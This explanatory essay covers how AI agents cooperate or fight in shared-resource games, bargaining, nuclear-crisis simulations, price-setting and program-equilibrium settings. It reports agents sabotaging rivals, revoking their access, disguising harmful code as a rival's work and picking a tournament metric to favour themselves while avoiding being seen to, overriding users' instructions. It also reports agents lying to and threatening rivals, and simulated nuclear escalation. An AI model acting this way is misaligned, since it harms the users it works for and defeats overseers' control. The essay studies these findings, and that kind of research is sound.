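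Suppose the lake is below its limit. A ton of fish left in the water becomes two tons next month, so a sole owner who is willing to wait should leave it there. But if five agents split next month's fish equally, an agent that holds back gets only 0.4 tons for the ton it gave up. Its restraint helps the group but leaves it worse off, as in the public goods game. Over many months, it is less clear that restraint hurts the individual, because an agent that empties the lake also destroys its own future catches.

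Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the fishery and two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, a pasture and a polluted river. The best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource alive for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most models never did. Without the discussion, the four most successful models overused the resource by 22% more. Adding one newcomer that pursued only its own profit cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33.3%.

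The agents overharvested not only out of selfishness but also because many of them could not work out the sustainable limit. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models on their own how much to harvest, none chose a sustainable amount more than 30% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to the agents' memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and survival improved by four months on average. Piatti and colleagues present this as moral reasoning of the "what if everybody did that?" kind, but the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, so the experiment does not separate the effect of moral reasoning from the effect of knowing the limit.

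### Where newer models stand

Newer models do better, though the tests have changed too. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used a version of the fishery in which each agent must catch 7 tons a round or draw on savings to stay in the game. Eight models played it five times each. The lake and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5% of runs, and no agent starved in 52.5%. These figures are not directly comparable with GovSim's 53.3%, because the fishery was the easiest of the three original scenarios and the minimum catch is new.

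GPT-5.4 Mini succeeded in all five runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 wiped out the fish in under three rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 never overfished, but it was so cautious that fewer than two of its five agents were usually left at the end. In 2024, single agents from many models often took more than the whole group could sustainably catch, but in Rehm's runs this happened in at most about 1% of harvests. When the newer groups overfish, it is because moderate catches add up to too much.

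Rehm also let the agents write and vote on binding rules. The share of runs in which nobody starved rose from 52.5% to 75%, although the improvement was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the lake's capacity shrank to 65 tons, the share was 5% with or without rules.

Agents do better in a milder dilemma. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a common pool, and each also earns a quarter of whatever remains after every round. An agent that takes something worth 1 therefore loses 0.75, so the temptation is small. GPT-5, o3 and GPT-4o sustained the pool in all five runs, and o4-mini did so in two. When Borah let one agent move last and take as much as it liked, GPT-5 failed in all five runs, while GPT-4o still succeeded in all five.

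Agents can also ruin a resource that selfish but patient agents would have preserved. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) gave four copies of a model a shared energy reserve that renews fastest at an intermediate level. Each copy's goal was to keep its own electricity running, and the copies could not communicate. GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3 all maintained the reserve when demand was no higher than its fastest rate of renewal. When demand was 20% above that rate, they drained the reserve, which reduced their own later supply.

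Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated that users who each maximised only their own supply, with a discount factor of 0.95, would keep the reserve going. The models behaved more like users who cared much less about the future. This was a failure of foresight more than a dilemma, because a better planner with the same selfish goal could have avoided it.

These models are mostly small or no longer current, so stronger ones may do better in all these tests.

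### A queue with 2.4 million requests

An experiment in Anthropic's August 2026 study of groups of agents shows how quickly software can exhaust a shared resource. The agents had to get jobs through a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They soon set up background programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

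This looks like a dilemma, since an agent that asks more often than its rivals presumably has a better chance of getting in, but everyone's requests together clog the system. Anthropic does not report how many jobs would have gone through if the agents had held back, so nobody can calculate a price of anarchy. The run may also have been extreme. But a program can keep trying long after people competing for restaurant tables or concert tickets would tire. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

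### Should copies cooperate?

Anthropic attributes the flooded queue partly to similarity: agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time. Some philosophers think that similarity can also get agents out of a dilemma. Take the two fishing fleets, whose payoffs are the same as the sellers', with a small catch in place of High and a large one in place of Low. Agents A and B manage the fleets, and they will meet only once. The argument for A runs as follows:

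1. B is a near-copy of A, with the same information and in the same position.
2. B will therefore very probably choose whatever A chooses.
3. A should choose the action with the highest expected payoff, given that A chooses it.
4. A gets more if both take a small catch than if both take a large one.
5. So, if the match between them is close enough, A should take the small catch.

Suppose B's choice matches A's with probability q. The small catch then gives A an expected payoff of 10q, and the large one gives 5q + 15(1 − q), or 15 − 10q. The small catch is better for A when q is above 3/4. At q = 0.9, for example, its expected payoff is 9, compared with 6 for the large catch.

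The third premise comes from evidential decision theory, which treats an agent's own choice as evidence about everything connected with it. Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion in 1983 through a slightly different argument, which he called superrationality. He argued that perfectly rational players in identical positions must arrive at the same answer, so they should consider only the outcomes in which they match. When he invited 20 friends to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma against one another, 14 defected and 6 cooperated. The defectors earned $43 each and the cooperators $15, so these human players were not similar enough for cooperating to earn them more.

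Causal decision theorists accept that the choices may be correlated but reject the third premise, because they think an agent should count only the effects of its action. A's choice does not cause B's; both result from the training that made the two agents alike. Whatever B is about to do, A gets 5 more from the large catch. Similarly, people who see a doctor often are more likely to be ill, but cancelling an appointment does not make them healthier. The philosopher David Lewis, who defended this view, called choosing an action for the good news it brings "managing the news".

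Evidential theorists can answer that the patient already knows how they feel, so cancelling tells them nothing new about their health, whereas A has not yet decided, so its decision will be new evidence about B. They also point out that pairs of agents that accept the argument earn 10 each, while pairs that reject it earn 5 each. Causal theorists reply that the agents who earned 10 were lucky in their opponents, and that either one would have earned 15 by defecting against the same opponent.

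Another reply is that A is deciding what its program outputs wherever it runs. If A and B run exactly the same program on the same input, with no randomness, they cannot choose differently, so the lopsided outcomes are impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed this idea in 2017 as functional decision theory. It is most persuasive for exact copies. Real agents usually have different prompts and histories, and they often pick their words partly at random, so it is uncertain how far the reply extends to them.

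The disagreement matters less for whoever designs the agents. A company whose model runs both fleets causes both choices, so even by causal standards it should prefer a model that cooperates with its copies. But an owner that controls only one fleet gains by giving its agent different instructions if the other agent will cooperate anyway, and doing so would also weaken the similarity on which the argument depends. When the agents are sellers, their owners would welcome the argument but their customers would not, because agents that followed it would both charge High.

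### What identical agents have done

In another Anthropic experiment, agents that could communicate played a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which badly reduced their rewards. Anthropic reports this in a single sentence and does not give the payoffs, the model, the number of rounds or the number of runs.

The result supports the second premise, that similar agents make matching choices. It also shows that matching does not guarantee cooperation, since copies can all defect. It does not refute the argument, which concerns what agents should do, and these agents would have earned more by following it. The result does not prove the causal theorist right either, because in a repeated game an agent can have ordinary causal reasons to cooperate, as defecting now may provoke the others later. The agents also may not have known that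 they were playing copies.

The one-shot games of Sinishaw and colleagues are a better test because the agents knew they were playing against the same model. At least one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, sometimes cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma. In Tewolde and colleagues' study, models played against each other as well as themselves, and almost always defected. Knowing that the opponent is a copy may explain some of the difference, but the studies also used different models and prompts.

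How long identical agents preserve a shared resource can depend heavily on how they reason about each other. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran five copies of a Qwen3.5 model without communication in GovSim's three scenarios, including the fishery. The resource lasted 26.5% of the 12 rounds on average. Telling each agent to predict the others and respond as well as it could raised this only to 32.2%, because an agent that expects the others to harvest has a reason to harvest first. When each agent instead worked out a division of the resource for the whole group and took its own share, the resource lasted 85.2% of the rounds.

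*Kant-Q* (2026) builds a similar idea into a Q-learner, which learns the single action that would be best if every agent took it. In the fishery, these learners caught 120 tons each, the sustainable maximum, and the lake survived the year. Ordinary Q-learners, each learning separately, asked for 42 to 48 tons on average from a full lake and emptied it in the first month. The Kant-Q learners' result is what the argument from similarity predicts for agents that follow it. But it does not settle the philosophical dispute, because the designer gave every agent the same rule, and a causal theorist would have advised that too.

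## Conflict between agents with incompatible goals

Agents are in conflict, in the narrow sense used here, when they spend effort on stopping a rival, for example by locking it out of a system, destroying its work or threatening to do so. Hammond and colleagues use the term more broadly. Agents that catch all the fish in a lake also harm one another, but only as a side effect of fishing. The puzzle is why agents that understand their situation would ever fight.

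### A settlement that beats fighting

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that wars between states use up resources. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding the losses from fighting. An explanation of war therefore has to show why the two sides could not find a settlement that both preferred, and not only that each expected to gain from fighting.

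Suppose agents A and B both want a block of computing time worth 100, which they can divide in any way. If they fight, the winner takes all of it. A wins with probability 0.6, and each side loses 10 by fighting. On average, A gets 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B gets 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. A therefore prefers any share above 50 to a fight, and B prefers any share above 30, which leaves A less than 70. Both sides do better with any deal that gives A between 50 and 70.

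More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let A win with probability p, and let fighting cost A an amount a and B an amount b. Both agents then prefer a deal to fighting if it gives A a share between p − a and p + b. The width of this range is a + b, the total cost of the fight, so such a deal exists whenever fighting costs anything. A stronger A can demand more, but the range stays the same width. This result assumes that the agents can divide the prize freely, that neither likes gambling for its own sake, and that they agree on p.

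Now suppose A believes its chance of winning is 0.8, while B believes A's chance is 0.4. A expects 80 − 10 = 70 from a fight and won't accept less. B expects 60 − 10 = 50, so it won't let A have more than 50. No deal satisfies both, because the two estimates differ by 0.4, or 40 units of the prize, which is more than the 20 units the agents would save by not fighting. If A had put its chance at 0.65 and B had put it at 0.55, both would have accepted any share for A between 55 and 65.

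### Secrets and bluffs

Fearon argues that differing estimates of the odds do not fully explain conflict. Two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, at least one must know something the other does not. They could share what they know, agree on the odds and settle, but each side gains by exaggerating its strength, so the other has little reason to believe it.

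Revealing a secret can also destroy its value. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. The Russians would not have believed Japan if it had announced that its army was better than they thought. Japan could have explained how it planned to win, but that would have made winning less likely.

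Agents can end up fighting even if they agree on the odds. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100, and both know that A would win a fight with probability 0.6. Fighting costs A 10 and costs B either 10 or 30, but only B knows which. A makes one final demand. B will give up as much as 70 if its cost is 10 and 90 if its cost is 30, so A can safely demand 70 or risk a fight by demanding 90. If q is the probability that B's cost is 30, A's expected payoff from demanding 90 is 90q + 50(1 − q), which is more than 70 when q is above 1/2. At q = 0.6, A does best to demand 90, and the agents fight 40% of the time. B can't prevent this by saying that its cost is low, because it would say the same if its cost were high.

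B may be able to convince A by doing something that B would not do if it stood to lose a lot from fighting. States mobilise troops partly for this reason, but Fearon points out that such signals often work only because they create a real risk of war.

### Deals that would not last

Sometimes both sides know everything relevant and still cannot reach a deal, because one of them would later gain by breaking it. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back.

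In the example, suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.45 if B does. A expects 75 − 10 = 65 from a surprise attack, so it will respect only a deal that gives it at least 65. B expects 55 − 10 = 45, so it will respect only a deal that gives A at most 55. Both agents would prefer any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 to an open fight, but under each such deal at least one of them would gain by attacking first. Repeating the game may not help, because the victim of a successful first strike may not survive to retaliate.

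A shift in power can have the same effect. Suppose the agents divide 100 today and another 100 tomorrow, and the winner of a fight takes everything from then on. A would win a fight today with probability 0.2, but it is growing stronger and would win one tomorrow with probability 0.9. If B fights today, it gets 0.8 × 200 − 10 = 150 on average. If B waits, it can expect 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 from a fight tomorrow, so A will have no reason to offer it anything then. Even if A gave B everything today, B would get only 100 by waiting, so it attacks.

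A and B would both prefer a deal that gives B all of today's 100 and 60 of tomorrow's. B would have 160, and A would have 40 instead of the 30 it can expect from a fight today. But B knows that A will have no reason to keep its promise tomorrow, so B attacks today. Fearon stresses that B is motivated by fear of the peace it would have to accept later rather than fear of being attacked.

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power underlie both surprise attacks and wars against a rising rival. Powell also doubts that secrets can explain long wars. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, and after a few years of fighting each side usually knows what the other can do. Learning more about a rival can even make war more likely. According to Powell, Britain became surer in 1939 that it would rather fight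 Hitler than satisfy him, because it had learned more about what he wanted.

### Prizes that nobody can divide

If only one agent can have the prize, A gets either 100 or 0, and neither is between 50 and 70. Fearon accepts that this could cause a war but thinks it rarely does, because the sides can usually pay compensation, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently avoided fighting over construction contracts by using lotteries to share them out.

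A lottery that A wins with probability 0.6 would give both agents the same odds as a fight without the losses from fighting. A would get 60 on average instead of 50, and B 40 instead of 30. But if B lost the draw, it would have nothing and could still expect 30 from a fight, so it would have a reason to break the agreement. Powell therefore treats indivisible prizes as another case where a good agreement exists but would not last.

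### Clashing demands and threats

Agents can also fight because several deals would work and they fail to settle on the same one. Suppose A and B each make one final demand at the same moment. They get what they asked for if the demands add up to 100 or less, and otherwise they fight. Demands of 65 from A and 35 from B are an equilibrium, and so are demands of 55 and 45. If A expects the first and B expects the second, they demand 65 and 45 and fight, just as the two cars in chicken crash when both go.

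Hammond and colleagues suggest that shared principles for choosing among equilibria could prevent such clashes. The best-known principle, proposed by the mathematician John Nash in 1950, is to pick the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over fighting. If A's share is x, the product here is (x − 50)(70 − x), which is largest at x = 60. But theorists have proposed other principles too, and agents that follow different ones can still clash.

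Suppose agent A threatens to destroy something worth 50 to agent B unless B pays it 20, and that carrying out the threat would cost A 5. If B refuses, A only loses by going ahead, so B has no reason to believe the threat. But if B knows that A's program forces it to carry out its threats, B loses 20 by paying and 50 by refusing. B could protect itself with a binding rule never to pay. Hammond and colleagues note that commitments can serve both extortion and defence against it. If each agent has bound itself without knowing of the other's rule, A carries out the threat and both lose.

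| Cause | Is the fight an equilibrium? | Would more capable AI remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in judging the odds | No. At least one side has misjudged its best response | Mostly, since better reasoners with the same facts should agree |
| Secrets and bluffs | Yes. Each side does the best it can with what it knows | Not by reasoning alone. The agents need a way to check each other's claims |
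| Deals that would not last | Yes. Waiting or trusting would be a mistake | No. Something has to make promises binding |
| Indivisible prize | Yes, if the loser of a lottery would fight anyway | Partly. Agents may think of trades or lotteries, but the loser must still accept the result |
| Clashing demands | Usually not. The sides are playing parts of different equilibria | Partly. They also need the same rule for choosing a deal |
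| Threats | Usually not, if someone has to carry one out. The threatener expected the victim to pay | No. Greater skill at hacking or at making binding commitments could make threats more common |

Hammond and colleagues suggest that more capable AI systems could still help by searching through more possible settlements, monitoring agreements or acting as mediators. Agents that can read one another's programs might also be able to make promises that humans cannot. But Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents may face harder disputes, just as adults can stop children from fighting and still fight each other.

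### Three agents and one codebase

An experiment by Anthropic shows that agents can quickly start fighting when their instructions conflict. Anthropic ran three copies of the same Claude model on separate virtual machines and told each to translate the same Python program, on a fourth machine, into a different language. At first, the agents had no information about one another. Anthropic watched them for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with each model.

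Every model that Anthropic tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents then sabotaged one another's work while protecting their own. They shut down rival programs repeatedly, revoked one another's access and disguised harmful code as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. In some, one agent won by force, usually by locking the others out. In others, all but one of the agents gave up, or all three accepted a truce. The rest never settled. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, and 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

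Mythos 5 had a high rate of truces, but some came after fighting. In some runs with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then reversed the lockout before they made peace. Anthropic concludes that cooperativeness does not simply grow with other abilities, and that a more capable model can use force sooner.

Several of the causes above seem to have contributed. The program could end up in only one language, so the agents could not each get part of what they wanted. An agent that locked out its rivals first could keep them from doing the same to it. The agents also initially mistook the results of conflicting instructions for hostility. Once they understood that the others were also just following instructions, they could often stop fighting, which suggests that this mistake caused much of the conflict.

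In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict with a tournament that compared how well the program ran in each language. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". When Rust won, the other two gave up the codebase.

Powell says this kind of agreement is hard to sustain, since the losers could have gone on fighting. But they kept to it by abandoning their users' instructions. People still controlled the outcome when the agents asked a human to decide, whereas in the tournaments, two of the three users lost without any say in how the agents chose the winner.

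All three agents in each run were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand and trust each other. The experiment doesn't show whether agents from rival companies would make peace as often.

How developers train agents for competition may matter as much as how capable the agents are. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude lied to and threatened its rivals in Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing vending machine businesses. Anthropic blamed training in business tasks and training meant to help the model withstand hostile agents. When it left both out of Opus 4.8's training, the behaviour disappeared. Developers face a difficult trade-off, however, because an agent that never fights back is easy to exploit.

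### Simulated wars and nuclear crises

Researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries. In the best-known early study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024), eight agents each ran a country and responded to one another over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from negotiating to starting a war. The simulations began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises this design. All five models tested escalated early on, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation. Nuclear attacks were rare. These models are now well out of date.

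*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the most detailed of the newer simulations. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then simultaneously chose one of 30 actions, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action did not have to match the announcement.

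Both sides made nuclear threats or other nuclear signals in 95% of the games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for limited military targets, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that were concessions.

After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. One reason may be that announcements did not reliably predict behaviour. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but at medium levels it went further than announced 70% of the time. Payne also built in accidents, in which the simulation replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one and told only that player. The opponent could not tell an accident from a deliberate escalation, and players had an obvious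 reason to call a deliberate escalation an accident.

Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the games without a deadline and in every game with one. It lost all its games against other models without a deadline but won 75% of its games with one. Restraint is less useful near the end of a game because the other side has few turns left to reward it. However, the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the storyline.

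Real crises may well go differently. Every game had a winner, usually by knockout and otherwise on the final balance between the two sides, so a compromise could not count as a success for both. This removes much of the reason to settle that Fearon's model depends on. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, one of them unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and in some scenarios told a player that its opportunity might not come again. The 21 games are also too few to compare the models precisely.

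A much larger study found far less nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to advise real countries in 151 invented situations, 76 of them crises. Varying the country and the wording produced about 380,000 answers. In the crises, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model.

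GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap. Payne counted whether a model used nuclear weapons at any point in a game, which gave it many chances to do so, while Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's models also faced an opponent that was escalating. The percentages therefore reflect the two designs more than how often an AI system would recommend a nuclear strike in a real crisis. In both studies, models made nuclear threats far more readily than they chose all-out nuclear war.

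The answers in the larger study were also unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and neither in others. The models recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear policies and some of the differences may make strategic sense.

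Their study includes neither an opponent nor a comparison with human experts. Its multiple-choice format also leaves out most of diplomacy, since a model could not negotiate, consult allies or ask for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of the questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, where the only other options were to cooperate or not. In all 14, the model proposed cooperating on certain conditions.

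## How repeated play and readable code make cooperation stable

Some deals to prevent a fight fail because one side would later gain by breaking them, and a promise between the two sellers to charge High fails for the same reason. But if the sellers will meet again, undercutting today can cost a seller its future profits, which may be enough to keep both at High. Agents that can read each other's code may be able to keep both prices High even if they meet only once.

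### Friedman's theorem

Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because they knew the first one in the 1950s, before anyone had published it. In 1971, James Friedman proved the version that matters most for sellers. Suppose the one-round game has a Nash equilibrium that gives each player i a payoff eᵢ, and some other combination of actions gives every player i a higher payoff vᵢ. If the players repeat the game and care enough about the future, the repeated game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which they play the better combination every round. The same is true of average payoffs above eᵢ for every player that they can reach by switching between combinations, for instance by taking turns.

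The players have to see what everyone did in earlier rounds, and there must be no round that they know to be the last. In a known last round, both sellers would charge Low, since they would have no future profits to protect. They would then have nothing to lose by charging Low in the round before, and so on back to the first. The game doesn't have to go on forever, as long as another round is always likely enough. The discount factor can include that probability.

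Friedman's proof uses permanent retaliation, also known as the grim trigger. Everyone plays the better combination until somebody deviates, after which everyone plays the one-round equilibrium forever. The threat is credible because no player can gain by doing something else while the others play that equilibrium.

For the two sellers, let δ be the discount factor. A seller that sticks to High gets 10 + 10δ + 10δ² + …, which adds up to 10/(1 − δ). A seller that undercuts gets 15 once and then 5 in every later round, or 15 + 5δ/(1 − δ). Sticking to High is at least as good if

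10 ≥ 15(1 − δ) + 5δ, which means δ ≥ (15 − 10)/(15 − 5) = 0.5.

For example, sticking to High is worth more than undercutting at δ = 0.6 (25 against 22.5) but less at δ = 0.4 (16.7 against 18.3).

In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out that a firm that can borrow freely at interest rate R has a discount factor of 1/(1 + R). At 5% a year, a seller that sets a new price every day has a discount factor of about 0.9999 from one price to the next. Impatience will therefore rarely stop software from keeping prices high, as long as rivals notice an undercut quickly.

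### More than two sellers

Now suppose that n sellers offer an identical product, so the cheapest gets every customer. If they all charge the same high price, they split a total profit of π and get π/n each. A seller that charges slightly less takes almost all of π for one round. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything afterwards. Sticking to the high price is worthwhile if

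(π/n)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.67 for three and 0.8 for five. It rises because, with more sellers, each has less to lose from a price war and more customers to steal. The threshold for the two sellers in the table is also 0.5, but this is a coincidence, because a seller there gains less by undercutting and each still earns 5 in a price war.

Ivaldi and colleagues restate the threshold for n sellers as an interest rate of at most 1/(n − 1) per round. For five sellers, the limit is 25% per round, far above any normal interest rate over a single day if prices change daily. So if five fast pricing agents fail to keep prices high, impatience is probably not the reason. They may have trouble settling on a price, which Ivaldi and colleagues expect to be harder in larger groups, or they may not see who undercut whom.

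### Retaliation when agents misread each other

Permanent retaliation works well in theory because nobody ever has to carry it out. In practice, agents sometimes misread a rival's move, for example because their price data are outdated. Suppose each seller misreads the other's price in 1% of rounds. At least one of them will wrongly see a Low about once in 50 rounds, and under permanent retaliation this ends cooperation for good. If they change prices every hour, cooperation will last about two days on average.

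Tit for tat is more forgiving. It charges High in the first round and then copies the rival's last price. Anatol Rapoport entered it in the two computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, and it won both. But when both sellers use it, one misreading makes them take turns undercutting each other until the next misreading. In the long run, each charges Low half the time, and they do better if they sometimes ignore a Low.

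| Strategy of both sellers | Response to an apparent Low | Long-run profit per round with 1% misreadings |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | Charge Low forever | 5 |
| Tit for tat | Charge Low next round | 7.5 |
| Generous tit for tat | Charge Low next round, but let one in three pass | About 9.9 |

But a seller can't forgive too often. If it ignores a Low with probability g, a rival that always charges Low earns about 15g + 5(1 − g), or 5 + 10g, per round. This is less than the 10 it would earn by cooperating only if g is below 1/2.

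Sellers can also punish with a short price war and then return to High, as some pricing algorithms have learned to do. Suppose both charge Low for a fixed number of rounds after an undercut. The undercutter gains 5 at once and loses 5 in each round of the war, so a one-round war can't deter a seller that values future profits even slightly less than present ones. Two rounds are enough if δ + δ² ≥ 1, which means δ must be at least about 0.62. Short price wars therefore require more patient sellers than permanent retaliation does, but sellers lose much less when a war starts by mistake.

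### Many equilibria, good and bad

Patient sellers can sustain outcomes other than High–High. If δ is at least 0.5, the threat of permanent retaliation can also sustain taking turns at undercutting, which earns each seller 7.5 per round on average. Low–Low in every round is still an equilibrium. More patient sellers could both charge High in slightly more than half of the rounds, with B letting A undercut it in the rest. A would then average almost 12.5 and B barely more than 5. B would accept this because refusing would mean Low–Low forever.

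So knowing that a result is an equilibrium of a repeated game does little to predict whether it will occur. Ivaldi and colleagues concede that economic theory "says little" about whether a particular industry will end up colluding, or on which terms. A prediction also needs a theory of which equilibrium the agents will reach, which might be based on focal points, how the agents learn, or what they initially expect of each other.

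Friedman's theorem also applies to both cooperation we want and cooperation we don't, because it depends only on the players' payoffs and not on the effects on the fish or the buyers. The two fishing fleets have the same payoffs as the sellers, so the same retaliation sustains their small catches at the same discount factor of 0.5.

An experiment with language models illustrates how much the theorems leave open. Besides testing one-round dilemmas, Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways to make cooperation stable:

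- repeating the game with the same partner
- changing partners each round but showing each agent the others' past behaviour
- letting agents delegate their choice to a mediator, whose plan they know in advance
- letting them sign contracts that attach payments to particular actions

Contracts, mediators and repeated play can each provably support, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any outcome that all players prefer to a one-round equilibrium. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best for capable models. Cooperation based on repeated play fell sharply when agents faced varying partners, as they would in many online markets.

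### Programs that read each other

Repetition lets agents respond to each other's past actions, and agents that can read each other's code can respond to what the others are going to do. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium for games in which each player submits a program that receives the other's source code as input and then chooses an action. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

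The simplest cooperative program charges High if the other seller's code is identical to its own and Low otherwise. If both sellers submit it, they earn 10 each. A seller that submits anything else faces a rival that charges Low, so it gets at most 5. High–High is therefore stable even in a single round. Game theorists call this program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

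However, CliqueBot is fragile because one extra space in either program makes both charge Low, even though the two would behave identically. The sellers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, and companies that write their agents separately have no reason to produce identical programs.

### Proofs and simulations

A more robust program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate. Bárász, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used one called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot charges High if it finds a proof that the other program will charge High against it, and otherwise charges Low. If the proof system proves only true statements, FairBot never charges High against a program that charges Low, so no program can exploit it.

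It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each seems to need a proof about the other, which needs a proof about the first, and so on. But they do cooperate:

1. Let X be the statement that both programs charge High. If X has a proof, both programs find it and charge High, so X is true.
2. This follows from the programs' code, so the proof system can prove it. In other words, the system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true".
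3. The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement itself.
4. X is therefore provable. Both programs find the proof and charge High.

Real programs cannot search for proofs forever, so *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) extends the argument to programs that only look for proofs up to a certain length. These programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

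Small differences in how programs handle uncertainty can still matter a great deal. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell asked in 2022 what happens when the cautious program meets a trusting one, which charges High unless it finds a proof that the other will charge Low. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved that the trusting program charges High and the cautious one charges Low (*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, 2026). Swapping the words High and Low turns each program into the other, so the two must choose opposite actions. No program can exploit the cautious one by charging Low while it charges High, so the trusting program must be the one that charges High. It earns nothing and the cautious program earns 15, so their combined earnings are 5 less than if both had charged High.

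Instead of using logic, a program can run the other's code and copy what it does, but two programs that simulate each other would never finish. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 solution, each program charges High immediately with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates the other. The chain of simulations eventually ends with a program that charges High, and every program along the chain copies that choice. A rival that always charges Low earns 15ε + 5(1 − ε), which is less than 10 if ε is below 1/2.

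This is the same condition as before, with 1 − ε in place of the discount factor. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, explain that such programs in effect simulate a repeated game. They also show that the method works poorly with three players, because each program would have to simulate two others. Each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is below 1/2, that average is more than one, and the number of simulations can grow without end.

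*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that a program that simulates its opponent can cooperate with one that searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so designers do not all have to choose the same fix.

Under these results, cooperation is possible but not certain. Two programs that always charge Low are also a program equilibrium, and a proven folk theorem for programs allows about as many outcomes as the one for repeated games. Duclaux and colleagues simulated selection in populations of eight programs, where programs with above-average earnings became more common. Every population reached full cooperation, but the result depends partly on which programs are in the library. With ten programs, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation.

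### What language models do with readable strategies

Until recently, almost no one could test these ideas on programs not designed for the purpose. In a 2013 tournament, programmers submitted programs that could read each other's code. Glass (2026) recounts in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* that the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played at random, because attempts to analyse it had failed so badly.

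Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave 12 models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the code had no comments or descriptive class names, and 84% when every name was a random string. Newer models would probably do better, but the test was easier than a real program game because the partner's behaviour was fixed and simple.

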